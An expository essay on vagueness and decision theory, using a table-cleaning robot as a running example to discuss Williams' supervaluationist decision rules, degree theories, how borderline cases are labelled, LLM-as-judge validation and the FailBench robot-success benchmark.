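A robot with 12 crumbs left on the table has to either stop or keep cleaning, whichever theory of vagueness is right. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how someone should choose when she knows all the physical facts but it is still indeterminate whether an option gets her what she wants.

### The Cabinet

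Williams borrows an imaginary machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man named Alpha will go into the Cabinet, and a man named Omega will come out, so altered that it is indeterminate whether he is still Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that takes about 100 dollars from Alpha now and pays Omega thousands later. This is a bargain if Omega is Alpha, but if he isn't, Alpha would do better to spend the money on a last party.

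Williams scores Alpha's life up to the Cabinet at −100 and adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for riches and 10 for the party.

| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a known 50 per cent chance of surviving, he could average the outcomes. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But the Cabinet case has no probabilities to average with. There are only two ways of making "same person" precise, which Williams calls sharpenings, and each gives Alpha a different utility function. The table with 12 crumbs has the same structure. Its sharpenings are the ten admissible cutoffs. If a clear table is worth 1, the table with 12 crumbs is worth 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five.

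Suppose the broker makes the offer many times, wiping Alpha's memory in between and varying the prize. Williams describes four patterns of response. Alpha might always accept or always reject, whatever the prize. He might invest only when the prize exceeds some threshold. (With even odds, the threshold would be a prize worth 20, where both options average −40.) Or he might be inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the same offer.

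Williams argues for the inconstant pattern by elimination. Someone who always rejects treats Omega as definitely somebody else and gives Omega's welfare no weight, while someone who always accepts treats Omega as definitely himself. Williams thinks a threshold makes sense for an epistemicist, who regards the matter as ordinary uncertainty, or for a degree theorist. A supervaluationist who keeps classical logic is left with inconstancy. Williams offers this as motivation, not proof, and it won't persuade anyone who already accepts one of the other theories.

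### Caprice and Randomize

To make inconstancy rational, Williams starts from a rule called Caprice, under which an option is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore invest or reject. But Alpha could obey Caprice and still invest every time, so Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha should choose at random, taking an option with probability k if a share k of the sharpenings favour it.

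Randomize explains the sorites neatly. Suppose we ask people whether a table with 12 crumbs is clear while one with 13 isn't. That is true on only one of the ten cutoffs, so people who follow Randomize will deny it nine times out of ten. They will usually deny it for any other pair of neighbouring tables too, which is why the premises of the argument seem so compelling. But they will never say that all the premises are true together, because each cutoff makes one of them false.

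The rule can leave Alpha worse off when choices come in sequence. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal for half the money back, enough for a mediocre party worth 5. Accepting is worth +5 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if he isn't, while keeping the investment is worth +100 or −100 respectively. The sharpenings disagree again, so Alpha randomizes again. A quarter of the time he will invest and then cancel, which leaves him 5 worse off than if he had rejected the original offer, whether or not he is Omega.

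Williams's remedy is for Alpha to keep a scoreboard of sharpenings. Whenever Alpha acts, he rules out the sharpenings on which that act was wrong, and he bases his next choice only on those that remain. Investing rules out the sharpening on which he isn't Omega, so he won't sell afterwards.

For a cleaning robot, this amounts to drawing one of the ten cutoffs at random when the job starts and keeping to it. Suppose the robot checks the table after every two crumbs it removes. With 20 crumbs left, it has a 1 in 10 chance of judging the table clear. If it carries on, that rules out the cutoff of 20, and the chance at 18 crumbs is 1 in 9. If it reaches 4 crumbs without stopping, only the cutoffs 2 and 4 remain, so the chance is 1 in 2. A robot that started the job with 4 crumbs on the table would judge it clear nine times out of ten.

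Williams finds the same effect in the forced march through colour patches, where someone who has just called a patch red feels strong pressure to call the next one red too. But he admits that the scoreboard doesn't allow for the backtracking that Raffman described, in which people who have switched colours reverse their last few verdicts.

### The objections of Elga, Moss and Bales

The repurchase offer is a version of a puzzle about imprecise credences, which are beliefs represented by a set of probabilities. Defenders such as James Joyce think vague or incomplete evidence calls for a set rather than a single number. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga argues against imprecise credences, partly on the ground that people who have them can go wrong over a series of choices.

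Elga also put a new puzzle to Williams. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting is wrong on both sharpenings, because Alpha knows that he will randomize later. If Omega is Alpha, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is worse than investing now. If Omega isn't Alpha, its expected value is −94, which is worse than rejecting now. Yet waiting seems obviously right, since Alpha can still do whatever he would have done now and be slightly richer.

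Williams considers several replies, including that Alpha is choosing among complete plans, such as "wait, then invest", but nobody can plan for every possible offer. He finds a reply he calls mind-making the most attractive, though he doesn't want to rely on it alone. If Alpha is confident that he will act rationally later, waiting becomes his best option on both sharpenings. On the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so he should be certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the other, he should be certain that he will reject, and waiting is worth −89.

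When Alpha chooses, he decides whether he is Omega and believes it from then on, even though the choice was arbitrary. A drawback of this reply is that, on each sharpening, he is certain what he will do while knowing that the chance of his doing it is 50 per cent.

Mind-making doesn't help if the broker offers the same small payment for letting a coin decide. The values are again 56 and −94, and no later choice of Alpha's can improve them, so flipping the coin is wrong on both sharpenings. Yet choosing at random with the same odds is fine. Williams accepts this result, because someone who chooses at random has settled the question and will act accordingly later, whereas someone who flips a coin has avoided it. This distinction is hard to apply to a robot, which chooses at random by calling a random number generator. Perhaps the only difference that could matter is whether the robot keeps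 to the same cutoff afterwards.

Sarah Moss's account of imprecise credences also challenges that requirement. She compares acting on them to facing a moral dilemma. A person's imprecise state doesn't settle which precise credence to act on, and the person acts on one they identify with at the time. They can later change their mind, and in Moss's view a sure loss across two choices doesn't always show that they were irrational. If she is right, Alpha might reasonably invest and then sell. Her view is more plausible for a person who has reconsidered than for a robot that draws a new cutoff every few seconds.

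Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, objects that Williams's theory permits too much. In his example, Alice is about to enter the Cabinet and can arrange for the person who comes out to receive $20,000 or $1. If that person isn't Alice, she doesn't care how much they get, so the two options tie. Bales adds a third option, involving her brother, that is best if she survives and worst if she doesn't, so no option is best on both sharpenings. Williams's theory then permits choosing $1, because it ties for best on the sharpening where she doesn't survive. But that choice would be absurd, since $20,000 is better if she survives and no worse if she doesn't.

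To build the same case with crumbs, suppose the robot has two brushes that take equally little effort, one leaving 6 crumbs and the other 12, and a vacuum cleaner that leaves 2 crumbs but has an effort penalty of 0.5.

| | Cutoff 2 or 4 | Cutoff 6, 8 or 10 | Cutoff 12 or more | Average over ten cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush leaving 6 crumbs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Brush leaving 12 crumbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
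| Vacuum leaving 2 crumbs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Caprice permits the worse brush because no tool is best on every cutoff and the worse brush ties for best on five of them. That can't be right, because the better brush does at least as well as the worse one on every cutoff.

Bales offers two repairs and doesn't choose between them. One keeps Williams's rule but excludes any option that another option beats in this way, so the robot may use the better brush or the vacuum. The other adds up each option's values across the sharpenings, with weights if some sharpenings matter more, and picks the highest total. The robot should then use the better brush. The first repair is a small correction that Williams could easily accept, but the second would require him to give up his main idea, because it can pick an option that isn't best on any sharpening.

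### From theory to score

Suppose again that the robot has 12 crumbs left and could get down to 2, with the effort subtracting 0.2 from the value of the result. If it finishes the job, the result is worth 0.8 under every cutoff. If it stops, the result is worth 1 under the five cutoffs of 12 or more and 0 under the five lower ones.

| Approach | Score at 4 crumbs | Score at 12 crumbs | Score at 20 crumbs | Choice at 12 crumbs |
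|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: credence that the table is clear | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | keep cleaning |
| Degree theory: degree to which it is clear | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | keep cleaning |
| Supervaluationism: set of values | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | none without a further rule |
| Worst case over the cutoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep cleaning |
| Best case over the cutoffs | 1 | 1 | 1 | stop |
| Randomize | 1 with chance 0.9 | 1 with chance 0.5 | 1 with chance 0.1 | stop half the time |

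The epistemicist's numbers depend on the assumption that she is equally confident in each of the ten cutoffs, and the degree theorist's numbers depend on the assumption that degrees match the share of cutoffs satisfied. Neither theory requires these assumptions. For example, an epistemicist who suspected that the true cutoff was low would give the 12-crumb table less than 0.5.

Both keep cleaning if the penalty for the remaining effort is less than 0.5, and stop if it is more. A supervaluationist has no single number to compare with that penalty, so she has to add a rule for choosing. The worst-case and best-case rules lose a lot of information, because each gives a table with 4 crumbs the same score as a table with 20. The Randomize rule keeps that information in the probability of each score. If a designer used it to assign rewards, the 12-crumb table would earn 1 in half the runs and 0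 in the rest, so a learner that averages over many runs would get an average of 0.5, as with a graded reward.

### Half-confident that a goal is met, or confident that it is half met

A score of 0.5 may reflect a hidden corner, as in the cereal box example, or a borderline state. If a box hides one corner on each of a hundred tables, and half of those corners are spotless and half filthy, a robot should be half-confident that each table is clear. If it calls them all clear, it will be right for 50 of them. A hundred tables with 12 crumbs each are all alike, so there is no such split to discover. A degree theorist would say the goal is half met on each of these tables.

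Schiffer builds a theory of vagueness on a similar contrast. He distinguishes ordinary partial belief, like thinking that you probably left your glasses at the office, from what he calls vagueness-related partial belief. Wright (2006) sets out the differences in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. Ordinary partial belief reflects ignorance, and it goes with beliefs about likelihood and with thinking that you could be in a better position to judge. Vagueness-related partial belief doesn't go with beliefs about likelihood in the same way. If progressively shorter soldiers march past, it would be odd to say that each is less *likely* to be tall than the one before, although it is fine to say that each is less likely to be over 5 feet 10.

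The two kinds of belief also seem to combine differently, as Schiffer's argument about Miguel suggested. Wright discusses another of Schiffer's examples. Suppose Tom Cruise is borderline bald and borderline fat, and you are 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, you should be only 0.36 confident that both are true. But if you are mildly inclined to call him fat and mildly inclined to call him bald, it doesn't seem irrational to be just as inclined to call him both.

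Schiffer therefore uses the fuzzy rule for conjunctions of borderline claims. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, finds the distinction compelling but shows that the rules don't work, because they have the same problem with related claims as fuzzy logic. If Tek is slightly taller than Tim and both are borderline tall, the rules may require you to believe "Tim is tall and Tek isn't" as strongly as "both are tall".

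The rules also fail when the two kinds of belief occur together. Schiffer requires your degrees of ordinary and vagueness-related belief in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. MacFarlane gives a case in which they do for each of two claims, but the total for their conjunction and its negation is only 0.95.

Wright instead questions whether vagueness could consist in these beliefs. If the concept of baldness makes us respond in this special way, then the concept was already vague. If it doesn't, someone with a neurological disorder might respond the same way when asked whether it will snow tomorrow, even though that question has nothing to do with vagueness.

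Smith, the degree theorist, thinks there is only one kind of degree of belief. He thinks your degree of belief in a claim should be its expected degree of truth. Suppose that, because of the hidden corner, the table is equally likely to have 6 crumbs or 16. The claim that the table is clear is true to degree 0.8 with 6 crumbs and 0.3 with 16, so your degree of belief in it should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. This expected value is the ordinary probability when there is no vagueness, and the degree of truth when there is no uncertainty. Smith argues that a degree of belief is a strength of tendency to act, and that a person can have only one such strength at a time. For example, someone facing a possibly dangerous dog can't both back away slowly and run off screaming.

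Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, replies that even if a person does only one thing, that action need not come from a single number. She also objects that Smith's formula leaves no room for individual judgement. Suppose Bob and Cam both know Tek's exact height, but Bob is more generous with the word "tall". It is natural to say that Bob believes more strongly that Tek is tall, but the formula sets both their degrees of belief equal to the actual degree of truth. The objection also applies to goals, because two instructors who see the same 12 crumbs may differ in how satisfied they are.

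A single number can also leave out something that matters for the decision. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* gives an example in which two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief make different decisions. The cereal box shows how this might happen. Suppose a robot earns 1 for declaring a clear table finished, loses 1 for declaring a filthy one finished, and gets 0 for making no declaration. If it is half-confident that the table is clear, a declaration has an expected value of 0. If it moves the box first, it can declare only when the table is clear, for an expected value of 0.5, so moving the box is worthwhile if the effort reduces the reward by less than 0.5. If the score is 0.5 because 12 crumbs are in plain view, the robot gains nothing by looking again, but a system that stores only the score can't distinguish this case from the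 first.

### Is a compromise score wrong on every cutoff?

Any one cutoff makes a table with 12 crumbs either clear or not clear, so 0.5 is not the right score under any cutoff. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, uses this reasoning to argue against compromise. Suppose a bag contains a colour patch that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. You should be certain that the patch is red if borderline patches count as red, and 0.5 confident if they don't. A compromise of 0.75 is wrong either way, so Williams concludes that it is definitely wrong.

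Under ordinary uncertainty, it would be a mistake to reject an option just because it isn't the best one in any possible case. Suppose ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. You can block one shaft, which saves all ten if you guess correctly and kills all ten if you don't, or you can do nothing and lose one miner. Doing nothing is second best wherever the miners are, but it is clearly the right choice if you don't know where they are. Williams thinks indeterminacy is different, and that an option that is wrong on every sharpening really is wrong.

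His 2014 paper applies this to a patient on the borderline between life and death. Suppose, for illustration, that an expensive treatment is worth 10 if she is alive and −10 if she is dead, a cheap and mediocre one is worth 7 or −2, and no treatment is worth 0. If you simply don't know whether she is alive, and think the odds are even, you should choose the cheap treatment, which averages 2.5 while the others average 0. But if it is indeterminate whether she is alive, Williams forbids the cheap treatment because it isn't best on either sharpening. You have to choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and none.

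This conclusion is hard to accept, and it depends on leaving intermediate values out of the set. Isaac Levi, who developed the theory of imprecise credences for ordinary uncertainty, required any set containing two probability functions to contain every mixture of them. Adding the mixtures of 0 and 1 puts every number between them in the set, so a score of 0.5 is no longer wrong on all of them. Williams says it would be ad hoc to require this for indeterminacy, since no admissible cutoff makes the table half clear.

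A degree theorist can reply that the argument assumes something she denies, that the table is really worth either 1 or 0 and a score of 0.5 splits the difference. She thinks the table is clear to degree 0.5, so 0.5 is the accurate score. Williams (2011) summarises Smith's positive reason for this view in *Nicholas JJ Smith*. On Smith's definition, a word like "bald" is vague if, whenever two people have very similar hair, the claims that each is bald are very similar in respect of truth. Tables with 12 and 13 crumbs are very similar, so their scores should be close, but any single cutoff gives some pair of neighbouring tables scores of 1 and 0.

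MacFarlane also defends degree theorists against Schiffer's charge that they can't explain why people feel ambivalent about borderline cases. If "the table is clear" is true to degree 0.5, then so are "it is true that the table is clear" and "it is false that the table is clear". Calling the claim true is then as correct as calling it false, which would explain the ambivalence.

So Williams's argument should persuade only people who already think that every acceptable way of valuing the table gives 1 or 0. Even they can often use an intermediate score, because a designer usually faces ordinary uncertainty as well. If the instructor would accept 12 crumbs on some days and not on others, there is a fact about what she will say today, but the designer doesn't know it. A score of 0.5 is then an estimate of the probability that she will accept the table, and hedging is as reasonable as it was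 with the miners.

### Goals with more than one part

Many instructions combine several vague goals, and different rules for combining their scores can give different answers. Suppose the instructor says "clear the table and dim the lights", and both results are borderline, scoring 0.5 each. If the two are independent, the probability rule multiplies the scores to give 0.25 for the whole instruction, while the fuzzy rule takes the lower score, 0.5.

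Schiffer's examples support the fuzzy rule here, since somebody who half agrees that the table is clear and half agrees that the lights are dim may well half agree that both jobs are done. The difference between the rules grows with the number of goals. With ten unrelated goals at 0.5 each, the fuzzy score is still 0.5 but the product is about 0.001, which looks like a definite failure even though none of the ten jobs has definitely failed. However, the fuzzy score depends only on the worst part, so it doesn't change if the table stays at 0.5 and the lights improve from 0.6 to 0.9.

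Multiplying is also wrong when the goals depend on the same cutoff. Suppose two tables have 12 crumbs each, and the instruction is to clear both. Whatever the cutoff, either both tables are clear or neither is, so the probability that both are clear is 0.5. Multiplying the two scores would give 0.25, because it treats one borderline question as two.

The fuzzy rule does worst when goals conflict. At 12 crumbs, it gives "the table is cleared and not cleared" a score of 0.5, whereas probability gives it 0. Two people in the same house could jointly give this instruction if one asks the robot to clear the table and the other asks it not to. The fuzzy score for satisfying both is 0 when the table is spotless or covered in crumbs, and highest at 11 or 12 crumbs, so a robot maximising this score would leave the table in a borderline state.

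A designer can avoid this by judging the whole instruction on each admissible combination of cutoffs, then averaging the results. That gives 0.25 for the table and the lights, 0.5 for the two tables, and 0 for the contradictory requests. It still gives about 0.001 for the ten unrelated goals, so a designer who shares Schiffer's intuition about such cases would have to report the ten scores separately.

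## How borderline states are labelled and what the labels lose

A designer who wants to average over the admissible cutoffs has no list of those cutoffs, only photographs and people to label them. The labels could make up for the missing list if they showed how people judge a borderline table, but often they don't, because the labelling form allows only yes or no, or because someone removed the doubtful photographs beforehand.

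### How people judge borderline cases

Suppose a large group of people look at photographs of tables with more and more crumbs. Nearly all of them will call the first few tables clear, and hardly any will call the last few clear. In between, the share will fall along an S-shaped curve. We can't tell from the curve alone whether each person has a sharp cutoff that differs from other people's or whether each person wavers. Both kinds of variation occur. The psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978 that people disagree with each other about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that individuals are also inconsistent in their own answers.

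Verdicts also depend on the order in which people see the cases, as in Raffman's experiment with blue and green patches. Psychologists call this hysteresis. If it also occurs with crumbs, a labeller who starts with the cleanest table may still call a table with 12 crumbs "clear", while one who starts with the dirtiest still calls it "not clear". Shuffling the photographs would stop the effect from biasing all the labels in the same direction. But there is evidence that people classify a borderline hue partly by comparing it with other hues they see, so a single label may still depend on the photographs shown around it.

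Participants in these experiments give one verdict on each case. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, asked about both verdicts at once. He showed 149 undergraduates a slide with seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. The circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed in the top pair, moved closer in each pair below, and touched the square in the bottom pair. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Two of the sentences said that the circle both is and isn't near the square, and the other two said that it neither is nor isn't.

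Average agreement with all four sentences was higher in the middle of the series than at the ends. The highest overall average, for the third pair, was 4.1, just above the midpoint of the scale. But the students disagreed about which pair deserved the highest rating, so averaging flattened the peak. Most students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7, and the most common maximum was 7, full agreement. The ratings of 76 students rose to a peak and fell again. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as we would expect from someone who thinks a contradiction can never be even slightly true.

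The result is awkward for several theories of vagueness. Fuzzy logic allows a contradiction to be at most half true, which fits the average of 4.1 but not the students who agreed completely. A contextualist could say that "near" changes its meaning between the two halves of the sentence, so nobody accepted a real contradiction. Ripley anticipated this by including sentences in which the phrase occurs only once, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square". Agreement peaked in the middle for those too, which is a problem for some versions of contextualism, for the reason Stanley gave. Ripley thinks two explanations do better than the rest, one on which the students weren't really accepting a contradiction and one on which they were right to accept it.

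A designer doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because she only needs to know that many people will accept both verdicts on a borderline case and that a form that allows only one can't record this.

Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, also found that people agree with apparent contradictions about borderline cases. They were responding to Bonini and colleagues, who had questioned Italian speakers and concluded that people treat vagueness as ignorance of a hidden boundary. Alxatib and Pelletier think Bonini's results partly support truth-value gaps instead.

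Adding a third answer to "true" and "false" is a hard way to fix the problem. People may take "true" and "false" to mean "completely true" and "completely false". When judging who is tall, they would then save "true" for giants and give a merely tall man the third answer. Or they may think the choices are about their own confidence, and use the third answer when they aren't sure. On a form about crumbs, they could choose it for tables with a single crumb and tables with a hidden corner, as well as for the tables with 12 crumbs that it was meant for.

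### One answer or every reasonable answer

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns text. Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate another AI system's outputs for properties such as helpfulness or toxicity. To check the judge, they collect several human ratings of each output, combine them into one "gold" label, and count how often the judge's ratings match this label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when more than one rating is reasonable.

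A rater can be asked to pick exactly one option (forced choice) or every option she considers reasonable (response-set rating). If the options are "clear" and "not clear", there are three possible response sets: only "clear", only "not clear", or both. Forced choice allows only two answers, so it cannot distinguish all three.

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the rating process into steps. Let θ be the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful. A matrix E holds the probabilities that raters overlook an option or tick one by mistake. Raters who accept more than one option then have to pick one, and a matrix F holds the probability of each pick. The forced-choice answers in the dataset therefore have the distribution F(Eθ). All the real differences in how people interpret the task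 are in θ, but the dataset shows them only after E and F have distorted them.

For example, suppose a hundred people label the table with 12 crumbs, and none of them makes a slip.

| Labellers | Accept only "clear" | Accept only "not clear" | Accept both | Share who answer "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Mostly torn, and pick either answer equally often | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
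| Mostly torn, and pick "clear" nine times in ten | 20% | 20% | 60% | 74% |

The second group produces the same label share as the first, which sees the table quite differently, and a different share from the third, which sees it the same way. Slips also change the share. If a tenth of the torn labellers in the second group fail to notice that "not clear" is also reasonable, it rises from 50 to 53 per cent. A classifier trained on label shares is therefore trained partly on what people do when they are torn.

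Infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced-choice data. We can recover the actual distribution from the data only if we know F and E, which Guerdan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, are the same for every rater. They acknowledge that people may not all pick in the same way. For example, a tidy labeller and an easygoing one could both accept either answer for the 12-crumb table, but the tidy one might still write "not clear" every time.

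Forced choice can also make a good judge model look bad. Suppose people who accept both answers usually choose "clear". A model that accepts exactly the same answers as people do for every table, but outputs "not clear" whenever it accepts both, will disagree with people about most of the borderline tables. A second model that accepts only "clear" for those tables will agree with people more often, even though it fails to identify the tables as borderline.

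Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judge models picked by standard validation performed up to 31 per cent worse than those picked by comparing response sets. In the earlier version of their paper, performance meant how well a model decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is.

The 31 per cent is a worst case, and it depends partly on simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice answers from people, so the researchers calculated the human response sets under various assumptions about how people choose when more than one answer seems acceptable. They took the range of assumptions from the language models, whose response sets they could collect directly. When the models rated whether summaries were fluent, the probability that a model giving the negative answer would also have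 accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. If people choose more consistently than that, or in the same way as the models, standard validation does less harm.

The remedies take fairly little work. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate F, and that judge models chosen with this estimate did almost as well as those chosen with full knowledge of F. They also recommend adding a "maybe" option where possible, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This instruction answers Alxatib and Pelletier's worry, since without it each rater would decide for herself what "maybe" was for.

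But a response set doesn't show why both answers seemed reasonable. A labeller might tick both boxes because the instruction is ambiguous, as with the spectacles and the tumblers, or because the table is a borderline case, with 12 crumbs on it. The boxes also don't suit people who would rather say that a table is neither clear nor not clear, a description Ripley's students accepted too.

### Benchmarks without borderline cases

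A simpler way to deal with doubtful cases is to leave them out. Navasardyan and colleagues did this when they built FailBench, a test of how well detectors can tell whether a robot has done its task. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, with each attempt labelled as either a success or a failure. Several of the sources had also recorded grades in between, so the researchers had to decide what to do with them.

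Navasardyan and colleagues excluded borderline attempts from their benchmark. One source had scored its videos from 1 to 5. They counted a 5 as success and a 2 or 3 as failure, and excluded the 4s as ambiguous near-completions. In another source, an operator had marked each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed, and they excluded the suboptimal ones. From a third, they excluded the clips marked as partial progress. They then inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced each wrongly or ambiguously labelled sample they found with another from the same source.

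FailBench treats one source in the opposite way. That source's operators had rated each attempt from 0 to 9, where 0 meant a robot fault, 1 meant that the robot finished but missed the goal, and 2 or higher meant success. FailBench keeps all of these attempts and merges the eight grades of success into one, so an attempt that barely passed has the same label as a flawless one.

Excluding doubtful cases makes sense because a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong needs questions that have a right answer. The excluded attempts also weren't all borderline, since some near-completions, like a peg that stops just short of its hole, are clear failures. Still, a detector's score on FailBench doesn't measure how it handles borderline states. Some tests of language models have the same limitation. When Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested judge models on pairs of responses in *Reference-Free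 Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, they kept only pairs with a clear winner, excluding ties.

The detectors did rather badly even after Navasardyan and colleagues had removed many of the ambiguous cases, so vagueness probably explains few of the errors. The researchers tested 13 detectors and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, averaged 0.77 across the sources, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether parts have made contact. Most of the errors look like failures of perception. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best detector's average by about 2 points, which also suggests that it had been missing some relevant details.

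The detectors mostly made different mistakes. In an average pair, both detectors misjudged only 28 per cent of the attempts that at least one misjudged. Disagreement between detectors is therefore an unreliable sign of a borderline state, because they often disagree about cases that are not borderline.

### Where the boundary goes when nobody labels the middle

Developers can also remove borderline cases from training data, and the effect there is easier to work out exactly. Suppose the training photographs show tables with 0 to 2 crumbs, labelled as successes, and tables with 21 to 100 crumbs, labelled as failures, with nothing in between. Take a very simple classifier that gives a table with n crumbs the score

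1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − n))),

where c is the boundary, the number of crumbs at which the score is 0.5, and a is the steepness of the curve.

If the boundary c is anywhere between 2 and 21 crumbs, every photograph is on the correct side of it. We can then bring the cross-entropy penalty as close to zero as we like by making a large enough. So the labels give no reason to put the boundary at 7 crumbs rather than 15.

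Training will put the boundary somewhere anyway. With a classifier this simple, gradient descent run for long enough moves the boundary towards the point halfway between the nearest success and the nearest failure, which is 11.5 crumbs. But the halfway point depends on how the classifier represents the number of crumbs, n. If it uses the logarithm of n + 1 instead of n, the halfway point is about 7.1 crumbs, and if it uses the square of n, about 14.9.

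| What the classifier works with | Boundary | Table with 9 crumbs | Table with 12 crumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n + 1 | 7.1 | failure | failure |
| Number of crumbs, n | 11.5 | success | failure |
| Square of n | 14.9 | success | success |

All three classifiers learned from the same labels. They would all get a perfect score on a test that left out borderline tables, so the test couldn't show that they differ on those tables. In a large network, the architecture and the details of training determine how the network represents a table, so they determine where a table stops counting as "clear", without any labeller or instructor having made that judgement.

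An instructor who would have stopped at 4 crumbs may get a robot that stops at 14, without anyone having decided that it should. This can happen even though each of the three boundaries lies inside the borderline region and gets every clear case right. There is some merit in the view that the difference is harmless if all such boundaries are acceptable. Supervaluationists would say that the classifier has made the word precise in one permissible way, and people do this too when they have to.

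The reply also works only if the classifier is responding to crumbs, and a network can use many other features of a photograph. Suppose most of the spotless tables were photographed in daylight and most of the filthy ones in the evening. Lighting then helps to separate the two groups, and there are no photographs of borderline tables to correct the mistake. The network might give a table with 12 crumbs in daylight a higher score than a table with 8 crumbs under a lamp. No way of making "clear" precise supports that ranking, because every admissible cutoff that accepts 12 crumbs also accepts 8.

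The steepness of the curve is just as accidental. Since the penalty keeps falling as the steepness a rises, longer training pushes scores closer to 0 and 1 on either side of the boundary. With the boundary at 11.5 crumbs, a table with 12 crumbs scores 0.44 if the steepness is 0.5 and 0.08 if it is 5. Neither score measures how people see the table. If the training set included photographs of 12-crumb tables with mixed labels, a score near 0 would incur a large penalty for each "clear" label, which would stop the curve from getting steeper indefinitely. So if the designer wants scores for borderline tables to be meaningful, forced-choice labels for those tables are better than none, despite their distortions.

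### When a model settles the question silently

General-purpose models increasingly produce the labels and verdicts. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the discussion people would normally use to settle the matter. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness.

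One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" in 2023 and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book. They point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under such a rule. Once the model has answered yes or no, someone reading the resulting list can no longer tell that the case was borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this a "loss of residuals" and suggest that a short explanation of why the case could go either way would often be more useful than a verdict.

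People also settle borderline cases all the time, as forced-choice labellers do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models are different because one model may answer the same kind of question for a huge number of users, because users tend to treat its output as final, and because institutions such as courts have procedures for giving reasons and hearing appeals. The last contrast is weaker for goal classifiers, since people who label photographs for a robotics company don't usually publish their reasons either. But the point about scale still applies, because one model may resolve in the same direction all the doubts that a hundred labellers would resolve in different ways.

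There is some evidence of this from robot detectors. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in their test, on attempts it had misjudged. The reasoning often identified the doubtful point, but the model still output "success". In one video, the robot had left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer to it. The researchers attribute such cases either to the camera angle or to an underspecified criterion for success. They inspected only a small share of one model's errors, without a fixed protocol, and say that none of these findings is statistically supported. They did measure the length of the reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so the errors don't seem to come from too little reasoning about hard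 cases.

Other detectors have the opposite bias. In one part of the test, RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically to detect robot failures, classified all 30 failures correctly but also classified 28 of 30 successes as failures. That is too extreme to be a policy about borderline cases, but it shows that a designer can't assume all detectors share a bias and apply the same correction to each. She would need borderline examples to measure the bias of the detector she is using.

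Using a model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts recovers only some of the information that the verdicts lose. Girrbach and colleagues asked language models whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as a score. These scores put pairs of responses in the right order at least as often as ordinary ratings out of 10 did. But most of the scores were close to 0 or 1, and they matched graded ratings from people and from GPT-4 less closely than scores from other methods did. A robot's success detector that outputs the probability of "true" could likewise rank tables sensibly but give almost none of them an intermediate score.

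Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. In a study by He and colleagues, a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, and disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, to be reduced by making the rules more precise or by restricting how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who discuss the study, think the disagreement shows that the rule leaves open a real choice on which reasonable people differ. They think it might be worse if all the models agreed, because nobody would then notice the choice.

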